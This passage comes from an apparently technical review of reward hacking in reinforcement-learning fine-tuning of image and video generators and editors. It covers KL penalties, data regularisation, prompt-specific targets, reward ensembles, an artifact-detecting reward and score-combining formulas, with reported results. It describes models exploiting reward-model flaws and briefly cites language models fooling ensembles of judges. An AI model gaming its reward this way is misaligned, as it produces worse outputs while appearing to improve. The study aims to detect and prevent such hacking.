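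This assumption is reasonable for small, noisy errors but poor for successful exploits. In the red-car example, the over-edited picture scored 1.1 above the average and the good edit scored 0.5 above. Weighting by the ordinary differences gives the over-edited picture 2.2 times the weight of the good edit. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights become 1.21 and 0.25, so the over-edited picture gets almost five times as much. Super-linear shaping would therefore speed up the hacking in this case.

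The experiments compared the method with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image models, and used HPS and CLIP as the rewards for both. UniGenBench++ is a newer version of UniGenBench with separate sets of short and long prompts.

| Model | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.66 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
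| Trained with super-linear shaping | 0.67 | 62.6 | 68.3 |

Shaping prevented most of the damage that DanceGRPO did to FLUX.1-dev, but it brought little improvement over the base model. The GenEval average held steady, although counting accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.64. On short prompts, the score for following a requested style fell from 86 to 82, and the score for written text fell from 38 to 28. On long prompts, the overall score stayed below the base model's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the short prompts in their training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a smaller and older model, had more room to improve, and its GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and to 0.53 with shaping.

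Sun and colleagues changed both the normalisation and the power, but did not test the new normalisation alone. Given GARDO's result, removing the group's standard deviation might account for much of the benefit.

They also tried the method on an editing task for online shopping broadcasts, where the model had to put a product from one picture in the hand of a person from another. The reward was based on whether the product was present, how closely it matched the original and how realistic the grip looked. In their examples, the editor trained with Edit-R1 often duplicated the product or added a detached hand, while the editor trained with shaping produced natural grips. They give no measurements for this task, so it is unclear how often either editor failed.

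### Prompts with different ceilings

GRPO always rewards the best-scoring image in a group relative to the others, including when all of them are about as good as the prompt allows. Training therefore keeps pushing scores up after the images have stopped improving, which is a problem even if the group is ranked perfectly.

Ba and colleagues assume that the highest score a sound image can reach depends on the prompt. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the top scores varied noticeably between prompts. Even a well-drawn picture of a simple subject such as "a grey stone" might never score as highly on a preference reward as a sunset. If training pushes both toward the sunset's score, the image model can probably reach it for the stone only by exploiting the reward model, perhaps by adding glowing colours.

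The paper attributes the problem to the common loss $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, where $R_k$ is the score from reward model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $C$ is a single target for all prompts. This loss has no stopping point, and changing $C$ does not create one because $C$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. A separate target for each prompt can provide a stopping point.

To set these targets, Ba and colleagues sample 50 images per prompt before training and score each with four reward models: CLIP, HPS, HP and ICT, which measures how well an image matches its text. They keep the images on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other image equals or beats on every score while beating them on at least one. During training, they take new images whose scores fall short of this front and match them to points on it using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move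 one set of points onto another. The loss is the total cost of the match:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m,j} \gamma_{mj}\,\lVert R(y_m) - R(x_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $R(y_m)$ is the list of scores for a new image, $R(x_j)$ is the list for an image on the front, and $\gamma_{mj}$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ above) is the share of image $m$ that the method matches to target $j$. The gradient of this loss passes through the reward models into the image model, as in DRaFT. The pull weakens as an image's scores approach its targets.

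Every 100 training steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for signs of hacking. If it finds any, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This process removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. Once only ICT and HP remain and training is stable, the system replaces the fixed targets with moving ones, drawn from the best-scoring images that the model produces during training. This second phase has no fixed ceiling and relies on the two remaining reward models being hard to exploit.

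Ba and colleagues measured how often a trained model's picture scored higher than the base model's on several rewards at once. If the scores were unrelated and training had no effect, this would happen for about 25% of pictures when two rewards are used and 6% when four are used.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Higher on ICT and HP | Higher on all four | Lower on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
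| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of four rewards (4:4:1:1) | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Prompt-specific targets, weighted sum | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Fixed front with optimal transport | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| With weak rewards removed | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| With moving targets as well | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Prompt-specific targets made almost no difference on their own. Adding optimal transport helped on ICT and HP, but fewer pictures improved on all four rewards. Clear gains came only after the system removed the weak reward models and switched to moving targets. These results only weakly support the idea that ignored ceilings are a main cause of reward hacking, and better support choosing reward models carefully. The first column also favours the full method, because that method's final phase trained directly on ICT and HP.

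Human votes provide more independent evidence for the full method. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the full method to the base model in 76% of comparisons and to one of the weighted-sum models in 80%. They preferred it to the model trained on HP alone in only 61%, which again suggests the choice of reward model matters a great deal.

### Following the reward model's own gradient

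Pareto-guided optimal transport is a direct gradient method, like ReFL and DRaFT. Researchers often suspect that such methods are easier to exploit than policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which use only the value of the score. For example, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this a known limitation but does not test it.

*ReDiF* (2025) gives two reasons besides direct access why the suspicion might be right. The random noise in policy-gradient sampling smooths out sharp peaks in the score, so a narrow flaw in the reward model has less influence, and a cap limits each update. But if both methods use the same random sampling process, they estimate the same gradient on average, and *ReDiF* acknowledges that policy-gradient training is "not immune" to hacking.

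Direct methods, which train an image model on the reward model's gradients, can push scores extremely high. In *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Wu, Hao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for two hours on four GPUs with several of these methods. Versions of ReFL reached an average Aesthetic Score of 9.6 to 9.9, and the researchers' own method, DRTune, reached 10.36, which is above the top of the human rating scale. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a picture with a very high aesthetic score may look worse, and they stopped training early when they made a model for general use. Human raters preferred that model, which was trained on HPS, to its base model in 69% of comparisons, so direct methods can improve pictures if training stops in time.

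These results don't show that GRPO would have produced better pictures at the same score, because direct methods also change the model faster. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that direct methods visibly changed FLUX's images within 30 steps, while GRPO needed more than 100 for comparable results. After the same number of steps, a direct method may show more hacking only because it has raised the score further. The paper adds that GRPO often needs a KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point and could also account for some of the difference.

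*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's developers observed less reward hacking but did not formally analyse why. *ReDiF* compares the two approaches using the same reward, starting model and computing budget, which rules out some alternative explanations. But its direct version also samples without randomness and sends the gradient through only part of the sampling process, so the comparison cannot isolate the gradient's effect.

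ReFL and DRaFT may also lead to a different kind of hacking, because they train only the last few denoising steps. Wu and colleagues tested a reward for left-right symmetry, which depends on the layout. Existing direct methods barely reduced the asymmetry, leaving it between 0.73 and 0.78, while DRTune, which also trains early steps, cut it to 0.06. Exploits under ReFL and DRaFT are therefore more likely to appear in colour and texture than in the arrangement of objects.

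*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* points out that if the best available feedback is not differentiable, developers who want to use a direct method must first train a reward model to imitate it. Even when the original feedback is accurate, this model adds errors that training can exploit.

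## Keeping the trained model close to trusted images

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit how far training moves the image model. The most common way is to penalise drift from the base model. Other methods keep the model close to a trusted dataset, to pictures from a stronger model or to the statistics of a large set of photographs.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of pictures has moved from the base model's:

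$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the policy's probability of producing picture $x$, and the average runs over the policy's own pictures. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical, and large if the policy often produces pictures that the base model almost never would. With the penalty, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $r(x)$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. As *GARDO* explains, the best possible policy under this objective is

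$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each picture keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose the base model produces only an honest picture and an exploit, and the reward model scores the exploit 0.2 higher. The odds of the exploit over the honest picture then rise by a factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ at $\beta = 0.1$, but only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ at $\beta = 1$.

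| $\beta$ | Exploit's gain over the honest picture | Exploit's share, from 50% | Exploit's share, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 55% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% |
| 0.01 | 485 million times | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The penalty works best against exploits that the base model rarely produced. With a small enough $\beta$, it hardly works at all.

The formula does not account for whether a picture's score is accurate. A picture that scores 0.2 higher because it really is better gains the same factor of 1.2 or 7.4, so good pictures that the base model rarely makes also stay rare. *GARDO* tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine. The base model was right 28% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 41% with $\beta = 0.04$, 56% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 77% with no penalty.

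Developers cannot directly compute the probability of a finished picture, so they usually penalise the squared difference between the two models' velocities at each denoising step. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that this penalty restricts the route from noise to picture, even where a different route would lead to the same pictures. GRPO uses advantages instead of raw scores, so $\beta$ values in real runs are not comparable with those in the table.

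### What the penalty saved and what it cost

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty, then measured picture quality on a separate set of prompts. The base model's task scores were 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text rendering and 21.72 on PickScore.

| Reward in training | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
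| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty prevented almost all of the loss in quality and lowered accuracy by at most a point. Training on PickScore did not lower the quality scores even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between PickScore and the other measures. But without the penalty, the model's pictures converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical results, both of which the penalty prevented.

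Some damage may have escaped these measures. In a test by Hong and colleagues, DeQA did no better than chance at telling clean pictures from defective ones, so a steady DeQA score is weak evidence that bent rackets or extra limbs are absent. Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still produced hacking.

The penalty also slowed training. Liu and colleagues matched the unpenalised scores by training for longer, but teams that fixed the amount of training saw a larger gap between penalised and unpenalised scores. In *GARDO*, a run with the penalty reached 0.81 on GenEval after 2,000 steps, against 0.94 without it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained the related Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. The score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with ordinary Flow-GRPO but only to 21.84 with the penalty.

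Choosing $\beta$ takes trial and error. Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a faster method called RAM, using the same amount of compute for every run. The model never reached a score of 0.95 at $\beta = 4$, but it did at $\beta = 3$. All three repeats reached 0.96 only at $\beta = 2$. When the penalty was weakened further to $\beta = 1$, some runs fell short of 0.96.

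### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

Penalising every picture is wasteful if only some scores are wrong. *GARDO* penalises about 10% of pictures, those whose training score looks too high. It ranks each picture within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If the training reward measures text rendering, a picture that beats 90% of the batch on it but only 30% on average on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

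The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy from time to time, so that an outdated base model does not hold back progress. Finally, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by that picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which rewards variety. These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
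|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| The same, with the variety bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain on GenEval and avoided much of the damage, but the HPSv3 score still ended below the base model's. Penalising every picture preserved that score better. The selective method also depends on its two extra reward models detecting the exploit. Aesthetic Score scored the defective picture higher in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so it would probably miss many malformed objects. Replacing the reference model is also risky, because any exploit the policy has already learned becomes part of the new reference.

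Others vary the penalty's strength. *PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) strengthens it as each picture becomes cleaner, which leaves early steps freer to change. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive penalty made a model trained with DiffusionNFT less prone to plain white backgrounds while its scores stayed high. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation but balanced reward and diversity less well than the paper's own method, which has no such penalty.

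### Replacing the base model with data

A policy can produce unrealistic images even when its KL divergence from the base model is low. The penalty compares the policy and the base model on noisy images that the policy produces. If these become unlike any the base model saw in training, its predictions are unreliable, so matching them offers little protection. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, tested a strong penalty on Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video model. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but later videos developed unrealistic noise textures.

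Ye and colleagues' remedy is to keep training the model on its original task. Each update uses both the scores of the model's own samples and the ordinary denoising loss on examples from a trusted dataset. These examples can be real or generated by the base model in advance. Ye and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this objective has the same kind of optimum as the KL penalty, with the dataset's distribution in place of the base model's. One precedent is *Bridging the Gap* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which added the pre-training loss to a reward for drawing the right objects, to keep Stable Diffusion 1.5 from overfitting to the reward.

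Ye and colleagues compared their method with two others on text-to-video and image-to-video generation, where the model animates a supplied picture. The vote columns give the percentage of comparisons each method won against data-regularised training, minus the percentage it lost. These figures are for the two-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Text-to-video reward | Text-to-video votes | Image-to-video reward | Image-to-video votes |
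|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| Data-regularised training | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest rewards, but people preferred the videos from data-regularised training. Flow-GRPO with the penalty did not raise the reward. Ye and colleagues call the usual form of regularisation the primary cause of hacking in diffusion models. The noise textures show that this regularisation can fail, but the votes cannot show that its failure contributes more to hacking than errors in the reward models.

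### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping means ending training before the images deteriorate, or returning to a version of the model saved before they did. It needs no second model or extra computing, but it needs a reliable sign that the images have stopped improving.

The training reward can't be used to detect when the pictures get worse, because it keeps rising as they do. In a vote reported by Ye and colleagues, people consistently preferred the base model's videos to those of models whose rewards had risen over 256 rounds of training. A second reward model may be no better. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS, the images became oversaturated, and three other reward models failed to detect it. Human inspection is more reliable but slow.

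Stopping training as soon as the model reaches its target does not avoid all the damage either. Passaro and colleagues examined the first saved version of each RAM run that scored 0.95 on GenEval. They measured diversity as the average difference between pictures for the same prompt, using a network trained on human judgements of similarity. The base model scored 0.302, and the three settings of $\beta$ that reached the target scored between 0.163 and 0.184, a drop of at least 39%.

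A KL penalty changes how the model trains, whereas early stopping only chooses when training ends. Liu and colleagues found that their penalised models could reach the same high reward as the unpenalised ones while producing better images, a result that no stopping point in the unpenalised run would have given.

### Retraining the reward model against reference pictures

Mao and colleagues use reference pictures to correct the reward model during training. They first had Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, make eight pictures for each prompt. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO on PickScore and kept comparing the average score of its pictures with that of the references. When the policy's pictures scored higher, they took this as a sign of hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimise

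$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\right)\right]$$

This loss falls when the reward $R$ is high for reference pictures and low for generated ones. If the policy has been raising its score with glowing colours that the references lack, retraining the reward should stop those colours from earning a higher score. GRPO then continues with the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. The method resembles generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones.

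Twelve evaluators compared the results on 100 prompts for each kind of reward. When both methods used PickScore as the reward, they preferred the new method to Flow-GRPO on image quality in 70.0% of comparisons. The two models had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, so the score did not reflect a difference that people could see. But Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3.

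They therefore tried a different reward built on DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They left DINO unchanged and trained a small classifier on its features to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones, using both whole pictures and random patches. Evaluators preferred the image model trained with this reward to Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. Its text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, well below the 0.91 achieved by training directly on text rendering.

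Part of the gain may come from copying a better model's style. Mao and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 directly on references. Evaluators preferred the DINO version to the fine-tuned one in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality. But the classifier can reward anything that distinguishes the references. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the model learned to draw anime. The references therefore need to have the qualities the developers want.

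### Scoring a whole set of pictures

A reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot detect that a model makes the same picture every time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, base the reward on a large set of pictures instead. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones through the features of an image-recognition network:

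$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2\,(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the average features of the generated and real pictures, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe how the features vary. A lower FID is better. If a model draws the same excellent dog every time, its pictures vary too little, which raises its FID.

Computing the FID usually takes about 50,000 pictures, far too many to generate for every update. Li and colleagues (not the *UniWorld-V2* team) instead keep a pool of 5,000 generated pictures. They replace 50 with new pictures of the same classes, recompute the pool's FID and give all 50 new pictures the negative of that FID as their reward. Every ten steps, they regenerate the pool with the current model.

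They tested this on SiT, a model that generates pictures from category names such as "goldfish". After 450 training steps, its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. When they instead trained the same model on ImageReward until the score levelled off, the FID rose to 34.26, and the pictures lost variety and developed strange rainbow patterns.

The comparison favours the new method because it trained directly on the measure used to judge it. A version of the distance based on DINO's features is a more independent check, and it also improved, from 230.39 to 164.88. However, the gains nearly vanished when Li and colleagues switched from the randomised sampler used in training to the deterministic one that developers normally prefer. They then used the reward to choose how to average saved versions of another model, a different problem where the deterministic sampler works throughout.

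Giving 50 pictures one shared score also means a bad picture can benefit from 49 good ones. Other methods give each picture credit for its own effect on the set. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) does this by leaving out one picture at a time, and *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) calculates how much the FID would change if a picture's share increased slightly.

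Passaro and colleagues apply the idea to the base model's pictures instead of real photographs, and keep the KL penalty as well. One version of their method adds this bonus to each picture's advantage:

$$\text{average distance to the policy's other pictures} - \text{average distance to the base model's pictures}$$

The first term discourages repetition and the second discourages drift. At a GenEval score of 0.96, diversity was 0.196 with this bonus and 0.174 with the KL penalty alone. A version that rewards only variety reached 0.225, 29% higher than the KL penalty alone, though its reward closely resembles the metric used to evaluate it. Both versions remained well below the base model's 0.302. The bonuses made each training step 3 to 9% longer.

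### What changes when the model edits a picture

All the experiments above used models that generate pictures or videos. Image-to-video generation is the closest to editing, because a supplied picture has to stay recognisable. Long and colleagues penalised drift when they trained an editor with SpatialReward, but still had to return to an earlier version after noticing hacking.

An editing model already has the source image as an anchor, which makes a second anchor harder to choose. The KL penalty keeps an editor near the base editor's usual behaviour, which may include copying the source image. Under the equal-weights reward described earlier, a copy scored 0.50 and a weak attempt 0.45. If the base editor copied 2% of the time and otherwise made weak attempts, the ideal policy would copy about 3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and all of the time without a penalty.

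The penalty can also preserve the base editor's faults. Suppose that on difficult instructions the base editor copies the photograph 90% of the time and makes a good edit 10% of the time, and that the reward model correctly scores the good edit 0.4 higher than the copy. The optimal policy would make the good edit 86% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 14% at $\beta = 1$. These are theoretical optima, which a real training run may not reach.

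Reference pictures and set-based scores more directly risk rewarding an editor for leaving the photograph unchanged. A classifier trained to favour real photographs would probably give an untouched one a high score, and a set of untouched photographs would have an excellent FID. To avoid this, the references would need to be finished edits, and the classifier would need to take the source image and instruction as input. Data-regularised training seems easier to adapt, since developers already fine-tune editors on examples of instructions and finished edits.

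Rewards for variety could cause the opposite problem. Images generated from the prompt "a red car" should vary, but edits of one photograph should all show the same house and street. If the reward includes a bonus for edits that differ from one another, an editing model can easily increase it by changing the windows.

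## Combining rewards and penalising known exploits

If one reward model scores saturated colour too highly, developers can add another that gives oversaturated pictures a low score. Training on several rewards at once reduces reward hacking where their errors differ, but does little about errors they share.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO, separately and together. For the seven-billion-parameter version, either reward alone lowered GPT-4o's realism rating, but the two together raised it from 0.55 to 0.57. Presumably HPS discouraged the bare scenes that raise a detector's score, while the detector kept the requested objects recognisable. Even with both rewards, saturated colours and malformed objects remained, because neither reward reliably penalises them.

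Adding more rewards with the same gap changed little. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, a training recipe that adds ORM and a question-answering model to HPS and the detector. Training the small Janus-Pro with this recipe gave a realism rating of 0.49, compared with 0.48 for HPS and the detector alone.

A larger set of rewards can do worse than a single one. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the multi-reward recipe released alongside DiffusionNFT. The recipe uses PickScore, HPS and a CLIP-based measure of text match throughout, and adds object and text-rendering rewards in some stages. The trained model had a win rate of 0.290 against the base model, compared with 0.461 after training on PickScore alone. Three of the five rewards are based on CLIP, so they probably share some errors, though the recipe also differs from the PickScore run in its training stages.

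### Why shared errors survive averaging

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging several judges can help. They study language-model judges, but the arithmetic applies to any scores. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error with two parts: $c$, which is the same for all judges, and $u$, which is specific to that judge. The error of their average score then has the variance

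$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging more judges reduces only the independent part of their error, not the part they share. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared, averaging four judges lowers it to 0.625 and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.505. Four such judges reduce the variance as much as 1.6 independent judges would, and no number of them can reduce it more than two independent judges would.

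Training favours the pictures with the highest scores, which the judges often overrate. Afrin and Shihab therefore also bound the error of the top-scoring candidate. If large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the top score among 24 candidates exceeds that picture's true quality on average by at most 2.5 standard deviations of the error in the judges' mean score. With the judges above, this limit is 2.5 points for one judge, 2.0 for four judges that share half their error, and 1.3 for four independent judges.

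Checking whether the reward models agree does not solve the problem. Four models that all overrate sunsets will all score the car higher under one. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal such a shared error, so detecting it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Experiments with language models fit this account. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining reward models reduced hacking, and that it helped more when the models differed in pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked on every model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother during training, but the language model still learned strategies that fooled all four. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves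 that averaging reduces hacking when the reward models are unbiased, and warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may not meet this condition.

That warning applies to image editing too. EditScore and SpatialReward both start from Qwen3-VL-8B, so averaging them may remove less error than averaging two unrelated judges.

Averaging still helps against random noise. *Edit-R2* (2026), which trains an editor to follow a series of instructions, reports steady improvement when it averages four scores from the same vision-language model. It also adds a separate reward for similarity between the input and edited images. This kept the editor from producing blurry, noisy pictures, which the vision-language model's scores had not prevented.

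### A reward for visible defects

Hong and colleagues found that none of the rewards they tested reliably detected malformed objects, so they built ArtifactReward for this purpose. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model. The researchers used about 200 generated images, labelled as clean or defective, to improve the model's prompt, and left its weights unchanged.

They began with a short, slightly ungrammatical question about whether the image had unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure then found images that the model classified wrongly, had a language model explain the mistakes, and used the explanations to write new versions of the question. It scored each version by the probability that the model assigned to the correct labels, kept the best and repeated the process. The final prompt lists artifacts to look for, such as irregular lighting, odd object placement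 and badly blended edges, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The reward comes from the probabilities of the model's two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "yes, there are artifacts" and 0.6 to "no", the reward is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. A probability provides more information for training than a yes or no answer and seldom produces ties.

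ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and defective images, tied in 2 and scored the defective one higher in 39, an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best existing model, reached 68%. For the handbag and toaster, where HPS and ORM had both scored the defective picture higher, ArtifactReward gave the clean one 0.79 and the defective one 0.44. Any overlap between the test pairs and the images used to refine the prompt would inflate the accuracy, so the training results are a stronger test.

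Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier training set-ups and ran the models on WISE, where GPT-4o rates the pictures. These are the results for the small Janus-Pro:

| Reward in training | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetics without it | Aesthetics with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
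| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every run, and the images matched the prompt slightly better. Adding one reward for a neglected fault improved realism more than the two extra rewards in T2I-R1 did. The larger Janus-Pro also improved, with realism under HPS rising from 0.47 to 0.66.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours were less exaggerated. The base model had scored 0.38, so the pictures kept most of the aesthetic gain from HPS. ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic rating only in the runs that included HPS, and raised it for the detector, whose pictures had been plain. Whether a gain of 0.12 points in realism justifies a loss of 0.06 points in aesthetics depends on the use. Someone making a poster might prefer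 the stronger colours, but the trade is worth making for an editor that has to return a believable photograph.

The benefits are smaller on LMM4LMM, a benchmark that uses fine-tuned language models to rate clarity, authenticity and aesthetics together. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised this rating from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding the object detector instead raised it to 0.448. With all three rewards, it reached only 0.449. The large gains in realism on WISE may partly reflect the similarity between ArtifactReward's question and the one GPT-4o answers.

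### Turning several marks into one

Editing judges often give separate marks for execution, consistency and visual quality, which developers have to combine into one reward. The formula determines how far a high mark can make up for a low one. Long and colleagues compared three formulas for SpatialReward, which gives two pairs of marks out of 25. The first pair covers success and over-editing, where a high mark means little over-editing, and the second covers naturalness and freedom from artifacts.

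The arithmetic mean averages all four. The "minimum" is VIEScore's formula, which uses only the lower mark from each pair. Long and colleagues' own formula first averages the marks within each pair, giving success a weight of 0.6 and over-editing 0.4. It then combines the two averages in a weighted geometric mean:

$$R = S_{\text{edit}}^{0.8} \times S_{\text{quality}}^{0.2}$$

The next table applies the formulas to invented marks for the red car. The marks appear in the order success, over-editing, naturalness and artifacts.

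| Edit | Marks | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good edit | 18, 18, 20, 20 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Untouched copy | 0, 25, 25, 25 | 18.8 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Red car, new windows and sky | 24, 6, 20, 20 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| Half-red car, new windows and sky | 12, 6, 20, 20 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The arithmetic mean scores the untouched copy almost as high as the good edit. The minimum gives the copy a score of zero, but it scores a fully painted car the same as a half-painted one when both pictures have the same over-editing score. If every edit in a group changes the windows and sky equally, the minimum gives the policy no reason to finish painting the car. The weighted geometric mean rewards finishing the car, but it scores the picture with the new windows and sky only one point below the good edit.

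On EditReward-Bench, the arithmetic mean matched human judgements 77.1% of the time, the minimum 77.4% and the weighted geometric mean 80.3%. Long and colleagues chose the weights for the geometric mean by trying many combinations on 2,000 separate examples, whereas the arithmetic mean weighted all marks equally. Some of the three-point advantage may therefore come from the weights rather than the geometric mean.

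Long and colleagues also trained OmniGen2 with two of the formulas. With the minimum, the editor's VIEScore rose quickly and then levelled off at 7.12. With the weighted geometric mean, it kept rising and reached 7.32. This fits the idea that training on the minimum corrects the worst faults first but then gives the editor too little information about the rest. But a difference of 0.20 on a ten-point scale is modest, and the smoother formula did not prevent the hacking that led them to discard the last 200 steps.

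*Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a geometric mean. Its editor has to place an object from one picture into a scene from another. A judge gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the edit reproduces the object, how well it preserves the scene, how well the two fit together, whether it follows the instruction, and visual quality. The reward is the fifth root of the product of the five marks, so a high mark on one criterion cannot easily make up for a very low mark on another.

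When Miao and colleagues instead had the judge assess all five aspects together, it tended to give nearly perfect marks throughout, and the editor collapsed into copying the background scene. The editor's mark for preserving the scene rose from 4.37 to 4.86, while its mark for following the instruction fell from 3.66 to 1.42. With separate judgements and the rest of their method, the instruction mark rose to 4.23. The experiment does not compare a geometric mean with an ordinary one, but it suggests that no formula for combining marks can help if the marks are unreliable.

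Multiplying scores therefore helps guard against copying, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' formula, but it cannot correct a fault that the judge does not detect.

### Rewards that take turns

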